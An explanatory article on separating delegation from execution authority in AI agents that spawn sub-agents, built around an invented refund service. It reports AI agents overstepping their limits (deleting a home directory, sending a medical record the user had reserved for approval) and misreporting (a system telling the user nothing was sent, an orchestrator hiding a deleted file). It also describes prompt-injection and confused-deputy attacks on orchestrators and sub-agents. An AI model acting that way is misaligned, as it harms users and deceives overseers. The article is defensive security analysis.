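# Separating delegation authority from execution authority in agents that spawn sub-agents

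## What it means to separate delegating from acting

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. Some agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of a job. Such an agent can assign work and grant permissions, and it may also be able to do the work itself, for example by paying out money or deleting a file. Separating delegation authority from execution authority means giving these two powers to different parties, so that the agent that creates sub-agents cannot carry out their actions. The idea has precedents in bookkeeping, where the person who approves a payment does not also make it, and in computer security research since the 1970s.

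### How an agent starts other agents

A language model only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software called a harness. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), which describes a harness built at Amazon, explains that a harness turns the model's requests into real effects and returns the results to the model. It does this through tools, which are operations such as reading a file or issuing a refund. The model writes a request to use a tool, including details such as an order number and an amount. The harness checks that the agent may use that tool, runs the operation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. Because the model never accesses a disk or a bank account directly, the agent can do only what the harness, or the service behind a tool, allows.

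An agent usually starts another agent through the same channel. In the framework described in AgentEnsemble's *Delegation*, a developer turns on one option for an agent, and the framework adds a "delegate" tool to the agent's tool list. The model calls this tool with the name of a second agent and a written task. The framework runs the second agent and returns its output as the tool's result. In L3M, a parent agent asks the harness to start a child with certain permissions, and the harness also checks the request against the parent's own record before admitting the child. An agent that divides a task in this way is called an orchestrator, the agents it starts are sub-agents, and starting one is called spawning.

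In an invented example, an online shop's refund service has an orchestrator that reads customers' messages and decides what each one requires. It may start three kinds of sub-agent: a reader, which looks up orders; a payer, which issues refunds of up to 200 dollars; and a mailer, which writes to the customer. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the orchestrator starts a reader to find the order, then perhaps a payer, then a mailer.

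### Two kinds of power

Delegation authority is the power to start sub-agents, assign them tasks and request permissions for them. Execution authority is the power to act directly on a protected resource. The refund orchestrator uses delegation authority when it starts a payer and assigns it to refund 60 dollars on order 4417. The payer uses execution authority when it sends that refund to the shop's payment system.

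Neither delegation authority nor execution authority depends much on how capable the model is. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system is able to do from what it has a right to do. They warn that without access controls "systems act to the limits of what they can do". A careless model with a working refund tool has execution authority that a brilliant model lacks if no tool accepts its refund requests.

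The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) calls the holder of a power a principal, meaning the entity to which a system grants authorizations and therefore the unit of accountability. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) apply the term to both people and AI agents, provided that each one's contribution can be attributed individually. If the reader, payer and mailer agents all log in with one shared account, they are a single principal to the payment system, however many agents the diagram shows.

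Agent platforms commonly let the same agent delegate and act. AgentEnsemble adds a delegate tool to the tools an agent already has. Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work*, a guide to the Hermes agent, recommends using child agents for long reasoning jobs and having the parent use the tool directly when a job needs only a single call. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the main agent decides when to delegate by reading short descriptions of the available sub-agents. According to Anthropic, the built-in sub-agents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, although most have a restricted set of tools. ZeroClaw Labs' *Delegation & SubAgents* describes a default in which a spawned sub-agent runs under its parent's identity and security policy, with the same tools.

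In these designs, the parent can keep its tools without interfering with the reasons for delegating. Nous Research wanted to keep intermediate results out of the parent's limited working text and to run jobs in parallel. Anthropic also mentions cost, since a sub-agent can run on a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which one session acts as team lead, assigning tasks and combining results. The title "team lead" describes a role in the workflow and does not by itself remove any session's tools. Chen and colleagues measured authority in three coding products and found that spawning an agent can simply give one more agent power that its parent already had.

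### A weak and a strong form

Proposals for separating the two powers differ in strictness. The weak form, which L3M uses, lets an agent give permissions to its sub-agents but never to itself. This stops an agent from expanding its own power by editing the record of what it may do, but a human can still give one agent both the right to spawn and a refund tool. Every L3M agent can also read and write files in its own directories, whatever its other permissions, so any L3M agent that can spawn can also act. Eisenach and colleagues describe stricter splits, such as having one agent compile a program and another run it, but present them as optional patterns.

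In the strong form, the agent that spawns sub-agents has no execution tools. Infobip's product manual, *Orchestration*, states this most plainly: "The orchestrator does not execute tools directly". Instead, the orchestrator interprets the user's goal, picks sub-agents, delegates to them and merges their results. Infobip's reasons are mostly about engineering: specialised agents can be maintained independently and run in parallel, and their failures can be contained. It does not list protection against attack as a benefit. The manual also offers a sample prompt that instructs the orchestrator to focus on planning and coordination rather than execution. Such an instruction works only as far as the model follows it, whereas withholding a tool prevents the orchestrator from using it regardless of what the model writes.

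O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* reaches nearly the same position from the security side. It argues that in a clean design, "privilege should sit only with the agent that touches the outside world". In its example, a payment passes through a bookkeeper agent to a banking agent. The banking agent needs authority over the account, while the bookkeeper needs only to know that the request came from someone entitled to make it. The article presents this as an ideal and concedes that current agent software makes it hard to enforce.

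Bucci and Lu favour a related split, between components that analyse or recommend and components that execute, because combining them raises the risk of premature or unauthorized action. They hold that a system which only recommends exercises no authority. Their distinction does not quite cover an orchestrator, because a payment sub-agent starts work as soon as the orchestrator spawns it, with nobody in between to accept or reject a recommendation. Spawning is therefore a form of authority and needs its own limits, even in an agent that has no other tool.

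The two forms also differ in whether they are compatible with attenuation, a common rule that a sub-agent's permissions may be narrower than its parent's but never wider. Huang (2026), in *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, and the O'Reilly article both call for strictly narrower permissions at every handoff. The weak form is compatible with this rule because the parent passes down part of its own permissions. The strong form is not, because an orchestrator that cannot issue refunds has no refund permission to pass down, and the agent that pays them can necessarily do something its parent cannot. The O'Reilly article also calls for a bookkeeper without banking authority, which is compatible with attenuation only if the banking agent gets its authority from somewhere other than the bookkeeper.

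No common standard yet specifies which form a product should follow. The two best-known protocols in the area are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents communicate with each other. According to O'Reilly, neither has a mature common way to authorize delegation. MCP's authorization model comes from a setting where a person clicks "Allow" and one program receives a token for one service. When one agent passes a subtask to a second, which passes it to a third, each step either reuses the original token, which permits too much, or has no token, which leaves no trace. Bucci and Lu's report might eventually contribute to a standard, but it is a version 0.1 pre-draft whose abstract is still a placeholder. Buyers told that a product separates delegation from execution therefore have to ask which of the two forms the vendor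 means.

### Where the idea comes from

The principle draws on four older ideas, two of them from the 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. *Least privilege* is the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, but they noted that the rule also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. In the refund service, the rule takes the refund tool away from the orchestrator, because the payer issues the refunds. But this result depends on how one describes the orchestrator's job. If the job is "handle refunds", the orchestrator needs the tool again, so least privilege alone does not lead to the strong form.

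Under the principle of *separation of privilege*, a lock that needs two keys is better than a lock that needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder, in a passage reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers. Once different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. An orchestrator that must go through a payer can be a two-key system only if the payer is able to refuse, because a payer that pays whatever its task specifies adds a step but no second key.

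David Clark and David Wilson brought *separation of duty* from accounting into computer security in 1987. In their model, users may change protected data only through approved procedures. Someone must certify that each procedure is sound, and the system keeps a list of who may run it. Their fourth enforcement rule, as worded in Bishop (2026), *Lecture 8*, lets only the certifier change this list and says the certifier "may not have any execute rights with respect to that entity". Of the four ideas, this one is nearest to the strong form, because whoever decides who may run the payment procedure cannot run it. The match is still loose, since Clark and Wilson's certifier approves procedures in advance and does not choose individual payments, while an orchestrator chooses a task and writes the instructions every time. In the refund service, the certifier is more like the engineer who defines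 what a payer may do, so extending the rule to the orchestrator is an argument by analogy.

Another rule in Bishop's outline applies more directly to the payer. A procedure that accepts unchecked data must make a valid change or none, for any possible value of that data. If an orchestrator reads strangers' messages, the text of a task it sends is unchecked data in this sense.

The last of the four is the *confused deputy*, a program that is induced to use its legitimate power for someone who lacks that power. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which in 1988 told a story about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare had given its compiler, the program that translates users' code, a licence to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing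 file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the company lost its billing records.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company's licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. He insisted that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody added the licence. The same thing can happen to an orchestrator. One that only reads messages and answers questions is fairly harmless. If somebody then adds a refund tool, the orchestrator can use the shop's authority to issue refunds while taking some of its instructions from strangers.

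Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorizes the holder to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written debugging output only to a file whose token the user had supplied, and a user with no right to the billing file would have had no token for it. Just moving the refund tool from the orchestrator to a payer gives less protection, because a payer that accepts any order number and any amount can also become a confused deputy.

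### The refund service, arranged in two ways

Suppose first that the shop's engineers give the orchestrator every tool: order lookup, refunds, email and the power to spawn sub-agents. The customer with the broken lamp writes in. The orchestrator looks up order 4417, finds that the lamp cost 60 dollars and writes a refund request, which the harness sends to the payment system. One model has read the customer's message, judged the claim and paid the money. The orchestrator could have started a payer sub-agent for the last step, but nothing required it to. Any checks the engineers built into the payer therefore apply only when the orchestrator uses it.

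Now suppose that spawning is the orchestrator's only tool, and the three sub-agents are the same as before. The orchestrator starts a reader, which reports the price and the delivery date. It then starts a payer to refund 60 dollars on order 4417 for a lamp that arrived broken. The payer, whose refund permission came from somewhere other than the orchestrator, issues the refund and returns a confirmation, and a mailer writes to the customer. If the orchestrator's model wrote a refund request itself, the harness would have no tool to run it. This arrangement uses three extra agents, each making its own model calls, where three tool calls would have been enough.

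The orchestrator can no longer bypass the payer, but it still decides whether to start one and what task to give it. If a dishonest message leads the orchestrator's model to wrongly output that the customer is owed 200 dollars for a 60-dollar lamp, the orchestrator can pass that figure to the payer, whose limit allows it. The shop then loses the money unless the payer, or the payment system behind it, checks the figure against the price on the order.

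## What can go wrong when one agent both delegates and acts

Taking the refund tool away from the orchestrator prevents some failures, limits the damage from others and has no effect on the rest. Many of these failures begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads and the model follows them. The refund service reads many messages from strangers, so its engineers should assume that some injections will succeed. Other failures can happen without an attacker. "Separation" here means the strong form, in which the orchestrator has no execution tools.

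### An injected orchestrator uses its own tools

If the orchestrator has every tool, an attacker has to mislead only one model. For example, suppose planted text in a customer's message leads the orchestrator's model to write a request to refund 200 dollars to the attacker's account. The harness then runs the request.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined that last step in the public code of three packages: the agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, none of them checks the values in a model's request, such as the amount or the account number, before the tool runs. They control which tools an agent can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, and they may check that a request has the right format, but a request with an attacker's account number can pass that check.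 Developers can add a stricter check or a human approval step themselves. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal code path changed a merchant's payout account to one chosen by the attacker.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often models make such requests when planted text presents the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind suited to high-volume work, attempted the unauthorized action in an average of 60% of trials, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The trials took place in a sandbox, so these rates show how easily a model can be misled, not how often companies lose money.

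Separation stops the direct version of this attack, because the orchestrator has no refund tool. However, separation is a form of capability gating. It restricts which agent has the tool but doesn't check the values the tool receives, so the orchestrator can still pass the attacker's figures to a sub-agent that can issue refunds. Developers often run sub-agents on cheaper models, so this sub-agent may also be easier to mislead than the orchestrator.

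Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tool and contains no language model. It allows a call only if the tool is on an approved list, restricted values such as account numbers are on their own approved lists, and any payment is below a ceiling. If repeating an action would do harm, it also requires a key that identifies duplicate requests. If an error occurs, it blocks the call. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to evade it and all 29 unauthorized calls that an attacking model produced in 40 rounds. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. An early version had let through a payment whose amount was the value "not a number", so even a simple gate needs careful testing.

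The lists and ceilings must come from the operator and never from a model's output, because otherwise an injection could change the rule along with the request. In the refund service, this means the orchestrator must not supply the gate's list of acceptable accounts. The gate also needs the order's price, because a fixed ceiling would still allow the 200-dollar refund on the 60-dollar lamp.

### A weak agent gets a stronger one to act for it

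An agent that lacks a permission can ask an agent that has it to act instead. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat this as a form of Hardy's confused deputy. They consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They also describe a variant in which the agent without the permission configures and starts the agent that has it. An orchestrator that can delegate but not execute does this legitimately whenever it starts a sub-agent that can make payments.

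Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated the problem in 2025 in Now Assist, a set of AI agents for ServiceNow's business software. He created an account that could submit help-desk tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorize that ticket, the system brought in a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket. Both agents ran with the administrator's privileges because Now Assist agents by default have the privileges of the person who starts the conversation. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the company, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all the tests.

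Three default settings made this possible. The available language models supported a feature for finding other agents, agents deployed in the same place automatically joined one team, and newly published agents were open to discovery by their teammates. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to state the risks more clearly. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident. CyberScoop describes a separate vulnerability in the same product. ServiceNow patched it and has no evidence that anyone exploited it.

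In Costello's test, the categorizing agent that read the stranger's text could not edit records itself, but it could still call on an agent that could. Separating the two agents therefore did not protect the records. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for such cases, but its other recommendations need only changes to settings: requiring human approval for powerful tools, and grouping agents into small teams so that harmless ones cannot call on powerful ones.

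Earlier that year, *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) described the same weakness in three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The attacks imitated the status reports and error messages that agents use to coordinate. In the basic case, the orchestrator asked one agent to read a file, received what looked like an error report, and then told a code-running agent to run the file. Attacks through a malicious web page got the frameworks to run harmful code in 45 to 64% of attempts, averaged across models, and succeeded every time against some combinations of model and orchestrator. Earlier injection methods, which target a single agent, almost never got the same systems to run such code.

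One agent's refusal did not always stop malicious code from running. In one AutoGen run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code, but a file-browsing agent then wrote some with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In the basic case, the orchestrator never needed an execution tool, so removing one would not have changed the outcome.

The frameworks and models in those tests date from early 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current products. Such attacks still succeeded in more recent work, however. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which tested a system of six agents in September 2026, reports success rates of 31% for attacks through messages between agents and 28% for attacks that spread through the orchestrator. It rates the orchestrator attacks as the most harmful per success, because one compromised agent can then affect the whole system.

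Separation alone does not protect against this failure. It also makes the orchestrator dependent on stronger agents for every action, so the system needs another way to tell proper requests from improper ones. Under the test in *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), a deputy is confused when it uses authority that does not belong to the context in which the request began. Suppose the shop records, when the message about the lamp arrives, that order 4417 qualifies for a refund of up to 60 dollars. A payer that then refunds 200 dollars has gone outside that context, even though its own limit allows the payment.

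Two recent proposals conflict with the strong form in the same way as attenuation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the delegation chain, and Reid and colleagues hold that agents cannot delegate beyond their current authority. If either rule counts the orchestrator's own permissions, the payer can never make a payment.

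### An attacker takes over a sub-agent

An attacker may also reach a sub-agent first, for example through a web page it reads. Separation then limits the damage if the sub-agent has only the tools its job needs, but many platforms give sub-agents far more. With only those tools, a compromised reader in the refund service can look up orders and return false results, but it cannot pay anyone.

*When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) assumes that one agent is already compromised and examines how far the harm can spread. It models a system as a tree with a main agent at the top. An agent with the "spawn" capability may create a child, which receives a role, a set of capabilities (such as starting or stopping other agents), a lifespan, and a rule for how much of the parent's memory it inherits. In this model, a child in a secure system sees only the memory it is supposed to inherit, uses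 only the tools and other resources its role permits, and can be stopped only by its direct parent or the main agent.

Cai and colleagues then identify four ways in which real frameworks break these conditions:

- A child receives the parent's whole memory, including any planted instructions.
- A child receives tools that its role does not require.
- A child continues to work from old information after the parent's memory changes.
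- One child can stop another child of the same parent.

They demonstrated all four in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. By default, OpenClaw gives sub-agents every tool except the four for listing, reading, messaging and starting sessions. A sub-agent can therefore act but cannot use the standard tool to start another agent, while its parent can do both. In one test, a sub-agent whose starting instructions had nothing to do with running programs made a disguised file executable, ran it and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw did not intervene at any step. The researchers had turned on command-line access for the experiment, so this result does not describe a default installation. It does show that preventing a sub-agent from starting others does little to contain it if it has broad access to the computer.

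In another test, the researchers taught the main agent to read out a certain file whenever someone wrote "popcorn". They then had it start a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, and the sub-agent also read out the file when it saw the word. An instruction planted in an orchestrator could spread to its sub-agents in the same way, no matter which tools the orchestrator lacks.

Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. All five reproduced the core behaviour, which suggests the fault lies in the framework. The paper gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the attacks work. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, were harder to exploit. Neither lets a sub-agent hold a continuing conversation, and both give it a narrower starting prompt. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to missing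 features and think each new feature could bring the problems back. Their proposed defence includes a registry that fixes each sub-agent's permissions when it starts.

A compromised sub-agent can also do harm through an orchestrator that still trusts it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) records a run in which a user wanted a summary of Python advice from a web page containing a planted instruction to delete a file. The first sub-agent fetched the page and deleted the file. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, opened the same page and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both responses, left both sub-agents in charge and gave the user the summary without mentioning the missing file. The second check did not help because both sub-agents read the same hostile text and had the same power to delete.

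### Authority changes on the way down, with no attacker

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorized. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case to motivate a benchmark that tests whether a user's limits still apply after ordinary delegation.

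The benchmark has 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. One task, for example, is to check supplier payments and prepare a batch without issuing it. The agent still has the tools to perform the reserved actions. No task contains an attack, so the only pressure on agents to overstep is their tendency to finish a workflow once they have begun it.

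Xu and colleagues ran the tasks with a single agent, with networks of two to eight peers, and with trees in which supervisors pass work down to workers. They tested five teams that each used one model, plus a mixed team described below. The table averages the results of the five single-model teams.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---:|---:|
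| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two peers | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Four peers | 86.3% | 0.8% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| One level of supervisors, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels of supervisors, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels of supervisors, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The trees finished more of the work but overstepped far more often. The number of agents does not explain the gap, since eight peers did no worse than two. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the task being restated at each level. A worker acts on its supervisor's version of the request, which may omit what users reserved for themselves.

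In one run, a user wanted a child's immunization record prepared for a school, with nothing sent until a nurse had reviewed it. The top supervisor included that condition in its instructions. A supervisor below it then passed on an empty message, and two workers, who had to reconstruct the task themselves, each sent the record to the school. In its final answer, the system reported to the user that nothing had been sent.

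Part of the increase with depth comes from deeper trees making more tool calls. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a one-level tree made about 19 calls per task and a three-level tree about 90, while the share of unauthorized calls rose only from about 0.8% to 1.2%. With Qwen3.7 Plus, that share rose about fivefold, so the extra calls don't explain the whole increase. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of depth from that of extra handoffs and tool calls.

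The mixed team, with OpenAI's strong GPT-5.6 Sol at the top and its cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano in every other position, took unauthorized actions in 24.9% of tasks in the trees. Sol alone did so in 1.0%, and Nano alone in about 9%. An all-Sol team also lost the user's limits in about 45% of runs across the peer networks and trees, usually at the first handoff, but its workers seldom acted on the omission, whereas the Nano workers often did. Testing Sol alone would therefore have made the mixed team look safer than it was, and cost pressure encourages that arrangement. The all-Sol figures appear to rest on 200 tasks per arrangement, although the paper gives 600, because its token totals and its count of lost limits both match the smaller number.

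Separation does not prevent this failure and could make it more likely, since the agent that receives the user's request is never the one that acts. The benchmark does not settle whether it does, because its supervisors could also use tools when combining their workers' results, so it never compares an orchestrator that has tools with one that has none. Its tasks are also artificial, in English, and do not include coding. A simpler and more defensible lesson is that the workers could overstep because they had tools for the reserved actions. A worker without a tool for sending records could not have sent one, however garbled its instructions.

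Xu and colleagues also tested two ways of checking each tool call. In the first, a separate model turns the user's original request into a rule for every tool, and the system stores these rules where the working agents cannot change them. In the second, each agent that hands on the task passes the rules along with it and may narrow but not widen them. Checking against the original request reduced unauthorized actions in all six configurations, and task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Some unauthorized actions remained, mostly because the experiment automatically approved every request for confirmation. When the researchers rescored the runs with every confirmation refused, the rate of unauthorized actions was at most 0.1%.

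Passing the rules down the chain nearly eliminated unauthorized actions but also stopped much legitimate work. In the worst configurations, it blocked 54.5% of the required calls that agents attempted and cut completion by 36.3 points. The delegating models removed too many permissions because they could not predict what later agents would need. Even when attenuation works as designed, it relies on agents that are already losing track of the user's limits to decide how to narrow permissions.

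### Sub-agents that outlive or stop one another

Reid and colleagues describe cases in which an operator terminates a supervisor while its sub-agents continue to run unmonitored. If the shop's engineers notice an injection and shut down the orchestrator, a payer it has already started may still issue the refund. Separating delegation from execution does not prevent this, and it removes the convenience of a single agent that does everything, where shutting down the agent also prevents any further tool calls.

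Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass a shutdown signal to every agent it started, that every agent have a time limit, and that the platform cap the number of agents running at once. They add that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work in progress, because a check made only at the start of a task misses later changes.

The opposite problem is an agent that stops another without the authority to do so. In another OpenClaw test, Cai and colleagues had the main agent start two sub-agents, one to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and another to update it every ten seconds. They then told the first, in ordinary language, to terminate the second, and it did. An attacker could use the same weakness to remove an agent that monitors the others. Taking execution tools away from the orchestrator does not prevent this, because the worker has a power that belongs with delegation.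 A thorough design therefore also denies workers the power to start or stop other agents.

Sub-agents that run at the same time can also act on outdated information. In the OpenClaw test, the main agent read a file marked as safe and recorded it as verified, while a sub-agent overwrote it. Neither agent received notice of what the other had done. Ordinary programs that share a file have the same problem, but separation gives it more opportunity to occur because one agent makes the check and another acts on it later. The refund orchestrator might confirm that nobody has refunded order 4417 and then start a payer, just as a payer from an earlier request completes the refund. The payment system should therefore check for an earlier refund at the moment of payment.

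### Failures that separation leaves untouched

A sub-agent can misuse even a power it needs for its job. The payer must be able to issue refunds for the service to work, so it can also issue mistaken ones within its limits. The cause may be an injection, a plain error or a hidden flaw in the model. Mellafe Zuvic points out that someone who tampers with a model before a company installs it can make a trigger phrase produce a harmful request, and that detecting such tampering is still an unsolved problem. Whatever the cause, a gate like ScopeGate stops only the requests that break a rule.

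A permitted message can also do harm through its content. In one run that Xu and colleagues describe, a user wanted an internal audit of help-desk tickets that contained sensitive data. Two agents sent the findings to an outside office, including which tickets held a social security number, a full card number or health details. The agents were not allowed to send any notice in that case, but an agent with permission to send messages could cause a similar leak. The shop's mailer has to write to customers, and a check on its tool's name cannot distinguish a harmless apology from an email that contains another customer's address.

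Adding a second agent to approve each refund would help less than expected if both agents make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An orchestrator and a payer built on the same model may well both accept a customer's false story.

Some losses involve no software fault. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* covers only failures of delegation that occur while the underlying systems work as designed. A customer can cause such a failure in the refund service by falsely reporting that an undamaged 150-dollar lamp arrived broken. The reader finds a genuine order, the orchestrator requests the correct amount, and the payer sends 150 dollars to the card used to buy the lamp.

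## Choosing where a sub-agent's authority comes from

The payer needs permission to use the refund tool before it can issue a refund. It could receive all of the orchestrator's permissions, some of them, or a set that the shop's engineers attached to the payer's role in advance. If the orchestrator has no execution tools, the first two options won't give the payer access to the refund tool.

### Full inheritance, attenuation and role grants

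Under full inheritance, a sub-agent receives everything its parent has. Developers can end up with this design without choosing it. Yu (2026), in *Metis*, describes a runtime for coding agents that computes a child's tools from four lists:

child's tools = (parent's tools ∩ role list ∩ call list) − deny list

∩ keeps only the items that appear on both sides. The role list contains the tools that this kind of child may use, the call list contains the tools chosen for this particular child, and the deny list removes tools that the role must never have. Metis treats a missing role list or call list as no restriction, so if a developer writes none of the three lists, the child gets full inheritance, even though the formula is meant to narrow permissions.

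Yu's evidence that the narrowing works is thin. With a permission check and a filtered tool list in place, a child could not carry out a forbidden action and saw none of five tools it might have used to escape its limits. With both protections removed, the action went through and all five tools were visible. Yu ran only one case under each condition and removed both protections together, so the test does not separate their effects. A Metis child also runs on the same machine as its parent, and the optional file isolation does not separate their network access or credentials.

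Some products stop sub-agents from delegating but leave them most of the power to act. Chen and colleagues found this in OpenCode, a coding agent. Under the settings they audited, a sub-agent of the main "Build" agent could edit files and run commands, but it could not start further sub-agents or write to the to-do list. The main agent could do all four. This is authority replication, meaning that the new agent can do alone what its parent could already do alone.

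Under attenuation, a parent can pass down only permissions it has. Grida's *Subagents*, a specification for agent software, gives a child the intersection of its parent's permissions and the permissions declared for that kind of child. *DelegateGuard* (2026) extends this limit beyond tools. A child's purpose, the kinds of data it may handle, its operations and the destinations it may send to must all lie within its parent's, and it must have fewer levels of further delegation left than its parent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also requires that a child's permissions expire no later than its parent's, and that its budget not exceed what the parent has left.

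The main attraction of attenuation is that a reviewer can read one grant and know the limit for every agent below it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that this limit holds for chains in which each handoff can only remove capabilities or add conditions, and in which a checkpoint verifies every handoff. The proof is by induction. If a parent's grant lies within the top grant, and a child's grant lies within its parent's, then the child's grant also lies within the top grant. Verification can also be fast. The paper cites a system called cA2A, which verified chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per handoff.

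Attenuation is less well supported than its frequent appearance suggests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reviews proposals for delegation chains and finds that they agree on narrowing permissions at each step, but it describes this as a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

In a role-grant design, the sub-agent's role sets its permissions. Cai and colleagues express the limit as

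Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b))

Here b is a sub-agent, ρ(b) is its role, and τ is a table of the resources each role may use. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. If the table lists "read order" and "refund" for the payer role, a payer can use at most those two tools. The parent's tools do not appear in the formula. The formula sets only an upper limit, so a payer with no tools would also satisfy it. A working design also needs an issuer, a service outside the agents that checks each spawn request and gives the sub-agent what the table lists.

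Cai and colleagues propose such a component, the Agent Capability Registry. When an agent spawns a child, the registry records which tools the child's role allows and which powers the child has over other agents, such as starting or stopping them. Nobody can change the record afterwards. Before each action, a checkpoint checks the record and blocks anything not listed. Only an agent's parent can receive the power to stop it. This rule would have prevented one Bitcoin sub-agent from terminating the other in the researchers' OpenClaw test.

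The registry is unsuitable for a spawn-only orchestrator because the spawning agent registers the sub-agent and may grant only permissions it holds. That limit brings attenuation back, so an orchestrator without a refund tool could not register a payer that has one. To support the strong form of separation, the issuer itself would have to copy the permissions from the role table and skip the comparison with the parent.

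### The conflict in the refund service

Suppose the payer's role list contains "read order" and "refund". The table shows which tools a new payer receives under each design when its orchestrator has every tool and when its orchestrator can only spawn.

| Design | Orchestrator has spawn, read order, refund and email | Orchestrator has only spawn |
|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance | spawn, read order, refund, email | spawn |
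| Attenuation | read order, refund | nothing |
| Role grant | read order, refund | read order, refund |

If an orchestrator can only spawn agents, a payer sub-agent that inherits all of its permissions can start more agents but can't make payments, and neither can the agents it starts. Attenuation leaves the payer with no tools, unless the orchestrator also holds permissions that it can pass on but not use.

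The system can support such permissions by keeping two lists for each agent, one of what it may use and one of what it may pass on. The refund orchestrator would have only "spawn" on its use list, and "read order", "refund" and "email" on its pass-on list. Both of a child's lists could contain only items from its parent's pass-on list. The pass-on lists would then never grow from parent to child, as attenuation requires, and the orchestrator still could not issue a refund itself.

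*DelegateGuard* partly separates delegation authority from execution authority by treating "delegate" as a different operation from reading, transforming or transmitting data. But it keeps all of an agent's operations on one list. In its example, an orchestrator starts a formatting agent that is allowed to transform and transmit data, and the orchestrator must itself be allowed to do both.

Another solution is for the payer's permissions to come from the shop's policy instead of the orchestrator, which still starts the payer. The policy covers looking up orders, issuing refunds of up to 200 dollars and writing to customers. If the issuer gives the orchestrator and the payer separate grants under that policy, both grants lie within it, but neither lies within the other. The proof in *Access Control for Agentic AI* still applies, with the shop's policy as the top grant.

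*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for data that organisations share with one another. The data's owner sets a ceiling on any sub-agent's access, and the agent that already has access may set narrower limits. The parent passes on a proof of identity and parentage, but a separate service grants the sub-agent's access rights. The ceiling limits only what the sub-agent can get from that service. A sub-agent that makes payments and isn't allowed to look up customers' addresses could still receive one from its parent in the text of its task.

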